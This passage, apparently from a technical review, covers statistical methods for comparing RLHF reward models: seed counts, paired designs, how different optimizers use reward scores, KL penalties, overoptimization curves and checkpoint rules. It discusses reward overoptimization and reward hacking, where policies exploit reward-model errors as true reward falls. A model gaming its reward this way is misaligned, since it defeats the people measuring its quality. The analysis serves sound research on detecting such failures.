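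Single runs remain common. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) compares a new training objective with GRPO using one run per configuration. In one comparison, the final training rewards were 0.510 for the new objective and 0.514 for GRPO at its best setting, a gap that a new seed could easily reverse. In another, GRPO's reward fell from 0.542 to below 0.1 while the new objective's stayed high. A drop that large is unlikely to be ordinary variation between runs, but one run isn't enough to tell how often GRPO would collapse under those settings.

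### How many runs a comparison needs

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) applied power analysis, a standard way to choose a sample size, to deep reinforcement learning. Suppose a team trains n policies on each of two reward models, and σ is the standard deviation between runs, including the noise from sampled answers. The difference between the two average scores then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times as large as this. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Solving for n gives

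n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

If σ is 0.4 points, as in *Bringing Value Models Back*, detecting a true difference of 0.4 points between two reward models requires about 16 runs per model, and detecting a difference of 1.0 requires about 3. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, so a difference of 0.2 requires about 63. Comparing two reward models with 16 runs each takes about 450 GPU-hours if each run takes 14 GPU-hours, and 9,600 if each run takes 300.

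The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when n is small, because it treats σ as known. The team has to estimate σ from the same few runs, so a t-test requires a larger observed difference. This raises the number of runs needed per reward model from 16 to 17 and from 3 to 4. With 3 runs per reward model, the chance of detecting a difference of 1.0 is about 64% instead of 80%. With five seeds per reward model, as in the earlier cost example, the team can detect a difference of about 0.8 points.

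Uncertainty about σ matters more when planning an experiment. The six runs in *Bringing Value Models Back* give a combined estimate of 0.41 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 1.2. Detecting a difference of 1.0 point would take about 22 runs per reward model if σ were 1.2, compared with 3 if it were 0.41.

Both calculations also assume that scores follow a normal distribution. Tanaka and Mahmood tested this on their control tasks and found significant departures from normality in about 68% of cases. Some distributions had two peaks, one for successful runs and one for failures. If training on a reward model collapses in 20% of runs, there is a 51% chance that three runs will include no collapse. When training can collapse, the team should report every run as well as the average, and it needs enough runs to estimate how often training fails.

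σ depends on what the team measures, so the team should estimate σ for the result it plans to report, after applying any rule for choosing the best checkpoint. The spread between runs also limits how closely a forecast made before training can match the result of a single run.

### Pairing runs by seed

A team can give each run on reward model A a partner on reward model B with the same seed, and then analyse the differences within pairs. If the scores within a pair have correlation ρ, the average difference has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. The required number of runs is therefore

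n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²(1 − ρ)/δ²

If the correlation between paired runs is ρ = 0.5, the number of runs needed per reward model falls from 16 to 8, or to 10 after the small-sample correction. Pairing doesn't reduce the number if ρ = 0, and would increase it if the correlation were negative.

Two runs that share a seed may have somewhat correlated results, because the seed can give both the same prompts in the same order throughout training. In *WinDOM*, the seed also determines which prompts are used, and an unusually helpful selection would probably benefit both policies. But after the first update, sharing a seed no longer keeps the sampled responses the same. If most of the variation comes from those responses, sharing the seed will have little effect.

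There is very little evidence on this. *Bringing Value Models Back* labels its additional runs "seed 2" and "seed 3" for both algorithms. If the labels refer to the same seeds and the first runs also share a seed, the correlation between the GRPO and VC-PPO averages is −0.24, but with only three pairs the true correlation could be almost anything. Even with 16 pairs and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.8.

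Until someone measures ρ, the correlation between results from runs that share a seed, a team should plan as if it were zero. Sharing seeds takes no extra compute, but a paired analysis can lose power if there are few runs and the correlation is weak. With three runs per reward model, the average difference must be at least 2.8 times its estimated standard error to be significant at the two-sided 5% level in an unpaired t-test, and 4.3 times in a paired one. The team should choose between the two analyses before seeing the results.

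Wang and colleagues started with six partly trained policies. They trained each one further against several edited reward models and an unedited control, using the same starting weights, seed and prompt order for every run from that policy. They compared each edited model with the control from the same policy. Any initial differences in length or formatting between the six policies cancel within each comparison, so the design is useful even if sharing a seed does not itself make the runs' results correlated.

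### One reward model or a recipe

Repeating policy training on one reward model shows how good that reward model is. This is the right experiment for a developer choosing between two finished reward models. Researchers often want to show more broadly that a certain loss function or more data gives better reward models. They then also need to account for the variation between reward models trained with the same recipe.

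Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured some of this variation in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds and turned each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. These had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. For summaries, the 25 models of the largest size averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further after a policy had trained on one of them, especially with a weak KL penalty.

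Two reward models can choose different responses that are equally good, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that one leads to a better policy. But Eisenstein and colleagues also found visible differences between policies trained for a dialogue task on five reward models with different pretraining seeds. With three of the five, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Part of the difference between the policies may come from randomness in policy training. With only one reward model, a researcher could have concluded that the recipe encourages lists, or that it doesn't, depending on the seed.

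Training many policies on a single reward model can give false confidence in a claim about a recipe. Suppose σ_R and σ_T are both 0.4 points. With 16 policies trained on one reward model, the average has a standard error of 0.41 as an estimate of the recipe's quality, nearly all of it from the choice of reward model. With 16 reward models and one policy trained on each, the standard error is 0.14. Both designs use the same compute for policy training, and the additional reward models may need little, as they did for Wang and colleagues.

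With only one policy per reward model, researchers cannot tell whether a poor result comes from a bad reward model or an unlucky policy run. To separate the two, they need to train several policies on each of several reward models. *WATERFALL* (2026) does this for reward functions written by a language model. It uses one seed to generate ten candidate functions and separate seeds for five or ten policy runs on each.

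Wang and colleagues also compared reward models trained on 20,000 and 80,000 preference pairs. On average over three starting policies, policies that switched to the model with more data ended with a smaller gap between the previous reward model's score and the stronger models' scores. This is good evidence about those two reward models, but weaker evidence that four times as much data generally helps, because only one model was compared for each amount of data.

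## Does the choice of training algorithm change which reward model wins?

It can, because the algorithms use different parts of the information in a reward model's scores. Best-of-N uses only which response scores highest, DPO uses only which response in each pair scores higher, and RLOO and PPO also use the size of the differences between scores. In the most direct test, three starting policies were trained with the same four reward models. Switching from RLOO to GRPO did not change the ranking of the reward models for one policy, but it eliminated a clear winner's lead for another.

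### What each algorithm uses from the scores

Suppose a policy writes four responses, A to D, to the same prompt. Two reward models, Wide and Narrow, rank them in the same order, but Wide scores D far above the rest. The table gives the scores and the advantages that RLOO and GRPO calculate from them. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, and advantages further from zero have a larger effect.

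| Response | Score, Wide | Score, Narrow | RLOO, Wide | RLOO, Narrow | GRPO, Wide | GRPO, Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.43 | −0.20 | −0.64 | −1.34 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.30 | −0.07 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.17 | +0.07 | −0.52 | +0.45 |
| D | 5.0 | 1.3 | +3.90 | +0.20 | +1.73 | +1.34 |

Best-of-4 returns D under both reward models, as it would under any reward model that ranks D first. RAFT, a training method used as a baseline in *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024), fine-tunes the policy on the best of several sampled responses, so it uses the same information as best-of-N.

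DPO trains on pairs by minimising

−log σ( β [ log π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x) ] )

Here y₊ is the preferred response, y₋ is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward model determines which response is y₊ and which is y₋, but its scores do not appear in the formula. Frick and colleagues paired responses by rank alone. Under that rule, Wide and Narrow produce the same pairs, so the resulting policies would differ only by chance and the evaluation could not distinguish the two reward models.

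RLOO compares each score with the average of the others:

advantage of response i = rᵢ − average of the other scores

D's advantage is 5.0 − 1.1 = 3.9 under Wide and 1.3 − 1.1 = 0.2 under Narrow. The sign of an advantage can also change. C scores 1.2 under both, which is below the average of the others under Wide (2.37) and above it under Narrow (1.13). RLOO therefore makes C less probable with Wide and more probable with Narrow, although both reward models rank it second.

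GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

This removes most of the difference in D's advantage, which is now 1.73 under Wide and 1.34 under Narrow. With four responses, no advantage can exceed √3 ≈ 1.732, so raising D's score from 5 to 500 would barely change its advantage. The relative spacing of the scores still matters, since C gets −0.52 under Wide and +0.45 under Narrow.

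With only two responses per prompt, GRPO also discards the size of the gap between their rewards. The higher-scoring response always gets +1 and the other gets −1 (or ±0.71 if the software uses the sample standard deviation). The number of responses per prompt therefore affects how much of the reward model GRPO tests.

### What PPO adds

PPO treats each token as a separate decision. The reward model's score is added only at the last token, and the earlier tokens receive only the KL penalty. A value model supplies the baseline. If it predicts a score of 2 and the response gets 5, the tokens generated after that prediction get an advantage of about 3. The size of score gaps therefore matters in PPO much as it does in RLOO.

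The value model lets PPO work with a single response per prompt, but it also introduces errors. It has to learn to predict each new reward model's scores, and some reward models' scores are harder to predict than others. A reward model whose scores occasionally jump from about 1 to 5 might do worse under PPO than under RLOO for this reason alone.

In PPO, the setting λ controls how much the algorithm relies on the value model's later predictions instead of the response's final score. At λ = 1, PPO uses the final score and needs the value model only as a baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues found that λ = 1 gave the highest training reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy, and that the reward fell steadily as λ decreased. Training reward is the reward model's own score, which need not match the true reward.

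PPO also clips its updates, which limits how far each token's probability can move on one batch of responses, typically to about 20% in either direction. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average and that turning it off made no meaningful difference to learning, so it probably does little to reduce the effect of a very high score.

Many implementations of PPO also normalise the advantages by subtracting their average over the whole batch and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes the reward model's overall scale but keeps differences in scale between prompts. Suppose one reward model gives Wide's scores on one prompt and Narrow's on another, and the baseline for each prompt is the average score of its responses. After normalisation over the batch, the top responses to the two prompts have advantages of 2.44 and 0.13, so the update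 mostly reflects the first prompt. GRPO normalises each prompt separately, which gives the same two responses advantages of 1.73 and 1.34.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a reward model by dividing their gold reward model's scores by 1,000 on half of the training prompts. The order of the responses to each prompt stayed the same, so the ranking accuracy was still perfect. But with RLOO, those prompts had almost no influence on training, and the true reward rose more slowly than it did with several much less accurate reward models.

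Dividing the scores would not affect best-of-N. Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one under that method. GRPO would cancel most of the division because it rescales the scores on each prompt.

Some reward models only pick the better of two responses and don't give either one a score. RLOO, GRPO and PPO need a number for each response, so developers have to convert the comparisons into numbers. *RRC* (2026) describes one way to do this. The policy generates a reference response by always choosing its most probable next token, and the reward for any other response is the probability that the reward model picks it over the reference.

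This conversion compresses large gaps. If B is the reference and the probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula, D's RLOO advantage becomes 0.48 under Wide and 0.05 under Narrow, so the ratio between them falls from about 20 to about 10. An evaluator should treat the conversion as part of the optimizer and keep it the same for every candidate reward model.

### Algorithms compared under one reward

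These differences show that the winner could change with the algorithm. Whether it does is a question for experiments, and most comparisons of algorithms can't answer it. A simple way to see why is to split the true reward of a policy trained on reward model r with algorithm a into four parts:

J(r, a) = m + q(r) + l(a) + i(r, a)

Here m is the overall average, q(r) and l(a) are the average contributions of the reward model and the algorithm, and i(r, a) is the effect specific to their combination. If i is zero, changing the algorithm moves every policy up or down by the same amount, so the ranking of the reward models stays the same. The ranking changes only if, under some algorithm, the weaker reward model's i exceeds the stronger one's by more than the difference in their q. An experiment with one reward model can show that one algorithm gives better results than another, but it can't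 separate l from i.

*DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a new algorithm, says that a clean comparison with PPO requires the same reward model, the same prompts and the same amount of generated text. The usual comparison with DPO does not meet this standard, because DPO normally learns from the original preference labels without a reward model.

In 2024, the main question was whether PPO was worth its complexity. Ahmadian and colleagues compared it with REINFORCE, a much older algorithm that treats the whole response as one decision and needs no value model. They tested two families of language models on two human preference datasets, one for dialogue and one for summaries. REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. RLOO, which extends REINFORCE to several responses per prompt, beat PPO, DPO and RAFT in every comparison.

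In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter policy on five preference datasets. DPO used the preference labels directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same labels. This comparison holds the data fixed rather than the reward model, but it still shows how the choice of algorithm can change the policy's overall performance.

| Preference data | DPO, average score | PPO, average score |
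|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, and the order of the datasets by average score was the same. Someone choosing between them on that score could have used either algorithm. But the order changed on reasoning tasks, where the policy trained on Nectar came last under DPO with 45.8 and second under PPO with 51.2. A developer who cared mainly about reasoning would have rejected Nectar after the DPO experiment but might have kept it after the PPO one.

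More recent comparisons also show that the better algorithm depends on what the evaluator measures. *Debate as Reward* (2026) trained a model to propose scientific ideas, using the same reward system with PPO and GRPO. GRPO scored higher on novelty (4.14 against 3.56) and effectiveness (4.46 against 4.24), while PPO scored higher on feasibility (4.09 against 3.82). PPO's novelty score was also lower than the untrained model's 3.77.

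In a controlled comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that the ranking of training algorithms changed between models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The algorithm that works best on a small policy may therefore not work best on a larger one.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, found something similar with a program that checks mathematical answers. For a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, PPO averaged 41.25, while two relatives of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, averaged 41.37 and 41.30. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, PPO averaged 67.67, a point ahead of DAPO and 1.6 points ahead of GSPO.

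The lead at 8 billion parameters is large enough to take seriously, but the error bars in these experiments are implausibly small. The reported standard deviation on AIME 2025 over five training seeds is about 0.05 points. The test has 30 problems and each policy answered each problem 32 times, so a single answer is worth 0.10 points. At the noise level that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for a similar-sized model on the 2024 test, answer sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.8/√32 ≈ 0.85 points, far more than the paper reports for five separately trained policies.

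Cheng and colleagues also compared PPO with their own algorithm, CBPO-Unified, using one learned reward model. CBPO trains the policy to match the exact solution to the training objective, which gives a target probability for every response. The size of the gaps directly affects these targets. If A to D were the only possible responses and started out equally likely, D's target with β = 1 would be 94% under Wide and 29% under Narrow.

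Starting from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model, CBPO-Unified won 8.1% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard v2, against 7.5% for PPO, with a language model as the judge. On MT-Bench, which grades answers to multi-turn questions, it scored 6.91 against 6.35. The Arena-Hard difference is too small to mean much, because a win rate of 8% has a standard error of about 1.2 points even with 500 independent prompts. The MT-Bench result favours CBPO-Unified more clearly, but the method also reuses stored responses that PPO doesn't train on, so the two runs differ in training data as well as algorithm. The experiment used only one reward model, so it can't show whether the best reward model for PPO is also the best for CBPO-Unified.

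### Several reward models under several algorithms

To test whether the ranking of reward models depends on the training algorithm, an experiment has to train policies on at least two reward models with at least two algorithms. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses several reward models, four starting policies and three seeds for each combination, but only one algorithm, RLOO.

Ivison and colleagues tested four reward models with both best-of-16 and PPO. At each of two sizes, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, one model was trained on UltraFeedback alone and the other on a larger mixture of datasets.

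| Reward model | Best-of-16 | PPO, UltraFeedback prompts | PPO, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 61.1 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 60.6 | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| 13B, mixture | 58.3 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 56.9 | 62.2 | 61.9 |

The same reward model won every time, but the smaller UltraFeedback model came last under best-of-16 and second under PPO. The gaps under PPO are small. With UltraFeedback prompts, the smaller model led the 70-billion-parameter mixture model by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance if each figure comes from one run. But retraining with a different mix of prompts produced the same order and a lead of 0.8 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

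The algorithm may still not be why the rankings differ, because the best-of-16 figures cover only the tasks that require long answers, while the PPO figures cover all the benchmarks. The ranking under PPO also depends on the task. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, the 70-billion-parameter mixture model was the best, with a win rate of 31.6% against 26.7% for the runner-up. Malik and colleagues also found opposite rankings under best-of-N and PPO in a separate experiment.

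Razin and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they used the same measure of true reward for both algorithms. They trained three policies of about 1 billion parameters on four public reward models, first with RLOO and then with GRPO, and repeated every combination three times. They scored the results with a gold reward model. The table shows how much the gold score rose, in standard deviations of the starting policy's scores, with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign.

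| Starting policy | Algorithm | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | RLOO | 0.097 ± 0.004 | 0.105 ± 0.003 | 0.124 ± 0.007 | 0.101 ± 0.003 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GRPO | 0.139 ± 0.002 | 0.150 ± 0.009 | 0.159 ± 0.003 | 0.140 ± 0.018 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | RLOO | 0.320 ± 0.014 | 0.280 ± 0.003 | 0.278 ± 0.006 | 0.274 ± 0.010 |
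| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | GRPO | 0.274 ± 0.013 | 0.290 ± 0.017 | 0.281 ± 0.029 | 0.279 ± 0.004 |
| Pythia-1B SFT | RLOO | 0.173 ± 0.009 | 0.176 ± 0.006 | 0.148 ± 0.004 | 0.108 ± 0.017 |
| Pythia-1B SFT | GRPO | 0.101 ± 0.005 | 0.131 ± 0.002 | 0.067 ± 0.014 | 0.080 ± 0.017 |

For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, switching to GRPO raised all four results by 0.035 to 0.045 and did not change their order.

For Llama-3.2-1B SFT, RM-Tulu-V2-8B won by 0.040 under RLOO but came last under GRPO. Its last place is weak evidence that it is worse than the others, since the four GRPO results lie within 0.016 of one another and some vary by more than that between runs. There is stronger evidence that it lost its lead, because the 95% interval for its difference from GRM-Gemma-2-2B under GRPO runs from about −0.05 to +0.02, which excludes a lead as large as the one it had under RLOO.

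For Pythia-1B SFT, every result was lower under GRPO than under RLOO, but by very different amounts. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was nearly tied with RM-Tulu-V2-8B under RLOO but clearly ahead of it under GRPO. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B lost more than half of its gain and fell from third place to last, though the gap between it and RM-Gemma-2B is within the noise.

An analysis of variance on the published means and standard deviations tests whether the algorithm's effect depends on the reward model. It gives p-values of about 0.002 for Pythia-1B SFT, 0.01 for Llama-3.2-1B SFT and 0.7 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. These are rough, because each standard deviation comes from only three runs. They suggest that the algorithm changed the gaps between reward models for two of the three policies. But no reward model clearly beats another under RLOO and clearly loses to it under GRPO.

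The experiment used only two responses per prompt, so apart from the KL penalty, GRPO used only the order of each pair, while RLOO also used the size of the gap between their scores. This may explain why RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead under GRPO on Llama-3.2-1B SFT. It ordered that policy's responses as accurately as any of the other three reward models, and its scores were more spread out than those of the two GRM models. If the wider gaps gave it the lead under RLOO, GRPO would have removed that benefit. With more responses per prompt, GRPO would use some of the spacing between scores, and the same reward model might win under both algorithms more often.

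In these results, a developer who tested reward models with one algorithm and trained with the other would have lost only a modest amount of performance. Choosing the reward model by its RLOO result and then training with GRPO would have given the best GRPO result for two of the policies, and a result 0.016 below the best for Llama-3.2-1B SFT. Choosing by the GRPO result and then training with RLOO would have given the best RLOO result for the same two policies, and a result 0.040 below the best for Llama-3.2-1B SFT, a loss of an eighth of the possible gain.

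A firm answer takes more runs than a comparison under one algorithm. The quantity of interest is now a difference between two differences:

[J(A, RLOO) − J(B, RLOO)] − [J(A, GRPO) − J(B, GRPO)]

With n runs for each of the four combinations and a standard deviation of σ between runs, its variance is 4σ²/n instead of 2σ²/n. An 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ therefore requires

n ≈ 4(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 31.4 σ²/δ²

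If σ and δ are both 0.4 points, this takes about 31 runs per combination, or 125 in total, compared with 32 for two reward models under a single algorithm. Detecting a change of 1 point with the same σ would take about 5 runs per combination, or 20 in total. A team that already knows which algorithm it will use can avoid the extra runs by testing its reward models with only that algorithm.

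## How do the KL penalty, training length and other settings change the verdict?

The settings of a training algorithm, like the choice of algorithm, can reverse a ranking of reward models. The KL penalty and training length control how far the policy moves towards the responses that the reward model scores highest. A policy that stays near its starting point seldom writes rare responses, so it hardly tests the reward model's errors on them, but one that moves far enough may write little else.

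### A ranking that reverses with β

The exact solution to the training objective multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), so the effect of β is easy to calculate. In an invented example, two reward models, X and Y, score a policy's three possible responses to a prompt.

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
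| b | 0.28 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.02 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The starting policy has an average true reward of 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.26. Y ranks the responses correctly but scores b only slightly above a. X gives its highest score to c, the worst response, which the policy rarely produces.

| β | Reward model | Final probabilities of a, b, c | True reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0.44, 0.47, 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
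| 1 | Y | 0.64, 0.35, 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | X | 0.01, 0.20, 0.79 | −0.59 | 2.79 |
| 0.25 | Y | 0.43, 0.57, 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

At β = 1, X multiplies the odds of b over a by 2.7 and of c over a by 7.4. Since c starts at 2%, it reaches only 9%, and the gain from b outweighs the harm from c, so X wins the comparison. At β = 0.25, the factors are 55 and 2,981, so c ends up with most of the probability and X loses badly.

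Dividing β by 4 has the same effect as multiplying every score by 4. X's lead at β = 1 came from the larger scale of its scores, which have a standard deviation of 0.51 over the starting policy's responses, compared with 0.20 for Y's. If the evaluator divides each reward model's scores by their standard deviation, Y wins by 0.64 to 0.26 at β = 1 and also wins at every other β.

Using the same β for every reward model is a fair comparison only if their scores are on the same scale. That scale should be measured by the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt, since adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't affect training. Dividing all of a reward model's scores by one number can't correct a scale that differs between prompts, as in the reward model that Razin and colleagues built by shrinking the scores on half of the prompts. An evaluator can also choose β separately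 for each reward model so that the policies end at the same KL divergence. In the example, X at β = 1 and Y at β = 0.25 move the policy by almost the same amount, and Y wins by 0.57 to 0.38.

It would be odd to reject a reward model because of the scale of its scores, since one line of code can divide them by a constant. Testing the scale as part of the reward model is reasonable, though, if a developer will put the model into a fixed recipe without looking at its scores.

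The scale of the scores matters less with some optimizers. Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies without a KL penalty and expected the scale to make almost no difference, because Adam, the update rule they used, adjusts its steps to the size of the gradients. GRPO also removes the scale, since it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores.

### Overoptimization curves

Rescaling removes the reversal between X and Y, but other reversals survive it. The evidence for this starts with Gao and colleagues, whose experiments with a gold reward model gave the first measured curves of overoptimization. They plotted the gain in true reward, R, against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted two formulas:

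best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain for best-of-N peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b·exp(a/b − 1).

The experimenters chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (a KL divergence of about 10). The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. It can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite, and the experimenters kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

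The two constants reflect different faults in the reward model. If its scores were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would rise by a fixed fraction of every rise in the score. Such noise lowers a but can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and so most of b, to errors that appear once the policy produces responses unlike the reward model's training data. The result of a short run therefore depends mainly on a, with b mattering more as the run gets longer.

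Suppose reward model P has a = 1.2 and b = 0.6, and reward model Q has a = 1.0 and b = 0.4. The reinforcement-learning formula gives these gains:

| KL divergence | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.57 | 1.45 |
| 7.4 (P's peak) | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 20 (Q's peak) | 1.34 | 1.79 |
| 100 | −1.82 | 0.79 |

P is better for a developer who stops training early, and Q is better for one who doesn't. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change this, because the table compares the policies at equal KL divergence.

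The published fits don't show how often such crossings happen. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for reward models of every size, with only b changing. Two curves with the same a meet at a KL divergence of 1, and after that the one with the smaller b stays ahead. The length of training therefore changed the gap between reward models that differed only in size, but not their order. A reversal like the one between P and Q requires reward models that also differ in a.

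Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, but at any given divergence the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalised policies scored higher on the reward model they trained on, which widened the gap between that score and the true reward. If this holds generally, an evaluator can trace the curve of true reward against divergence by saving checkpoints from one run without a penalty, instead of doing a separate run for every penalty coefficient β. But Gao and colleagues used mostly default values for PPO, and they had seen signs that the result was sensitive to other settings.

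Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly doubled d, the distance along the curve. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits best-of-N is too tight for PPO. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms.

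### What later work confirms and disputes

Later experiments have found the same rise and fall with other algorithms but give less support to the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d, the best-of-N formula. These data therefore don't settle whether the formula should use log d or d, which matters a good deal for extrapolation.

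The rise and fall is also only one of four possible shapes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proves that under best-of-N the true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The proof also covers exponential weighting like that in the exact solution, but not a policy that training has moved only part of the way to that solution. Under exponential weighting, the turning point is where the score and the true reward have zero covariance over the policy's current responses. For reward model X this happens at β ≈ 0.88, with a true reward of 0.384. At any smaller β, pushing the score higher lowers the average true reward. Finding this point requires a sample of responses with known true rewards, so a developer who has only the reward model can't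 find it.

The right amount of optimization also depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model where true rewards follow a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of preference comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the chance that a response is relevant to a prompt. The limit grows with √K, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, until K reaches roughly log(pM). Beyond that point, the data can't support any further gain.

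Aouad and colleagues then trained reward models on M comparisons, with M from 600 to 300,000, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N reached at any N. For the smallest reward models, with noiseless labels, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. This is strong evidence that the peak grows slowly with M, but weaker evidence that it grows as √log M specifically. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons roughly doubles log M, so in theory the KL divergence at which true reward peaks also about doubles. An evaluator who stops every policy at the same KL divergence may therefore go past the peak for one reward model and stop well short of it for another. The experiments used best-of-N and exponential weighting, and the same test still needs to be done with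 trained policies.

Whether the KL penalty is only a form of early stopping is still an open question, although one study shows that changing the update itself can do more. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise posts with Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With β = 0.01, the true reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell. The final policy won 21.0% of comparisons with human-written summaries, up from 15.7% for the starting policy. With β = 0.001, the true reward collapsed, so the larger penalty kept it from falling as far but didn't hold the policy at its best point.

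Ono and colleagues then changed the update so that a response got less weight, or even negative weight, if a small change to the reward model would flip the sign of its advantage. With the same β, the win rate rose to 60.0%, and the final true reward was higher than the ordinary run's peak, so even perfect early stopping could not have closed the gap. The curve of true reward against KL divergence therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the reward model, even if β only determines how far along the curve the policy goes.

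### When to stop and which checkpoint to judge

An evaluator needs a rule for choosing the policy to judge. Four are common, and they answer different questions.

| Rule | Question it answers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of steps | Which reward model gives the better policy for the same training time? | One policy may have moved much further than the other |
| Same KL divergence | Which gives more true reward for the same movement? | The chosen distance may suit one reward model's peak |
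| Last checkpoint, once training has settled or the budget has run out | What will a developer get who can't measure the true reward? | The result depends heavily on β and on the budget |
| Best checkpoint by true reward | How good a policy can the reward model produce with perfect stopping? | It hides overoptimization and inflates the score |

For the invented reward models P and Q, P wins by 0.12 if both runs stop at a KL divergence of 4. If each policy is compared at its best, Q wins by 0.16. If both runs continue to a KL divergence of 100, Q wins by 2.6, but its policy is much worse than it was earlier.

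Real runs can diverge just as suddenly. Fakoor and colleagues compared GRPO with their own objective while generating responses in low-precision arithmetic. After 15 iterations, the two policies solved 49.9% and 47.8% of a set of competition problems. After 30, GRPO's policy solved 2.9% and the other 52.9%. This experiment compared algorithms, with one run each, but a comparison of reward models that stopped at iteration 15 would miss the same kind of collapse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a ranking of edited reward models had reversed by step 200.

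Choosing the best checkpoint also favours lucky measurements. Suppose a run has ten equally good checkpoints, each measured with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The highest of the ten measurements is on average 1.54σ above the true value, so if σ is 0.4 points, the run appears about 0.6 points better than it is. The bias is 1.16σ with five checkpoints and 1.87σ with twenty.

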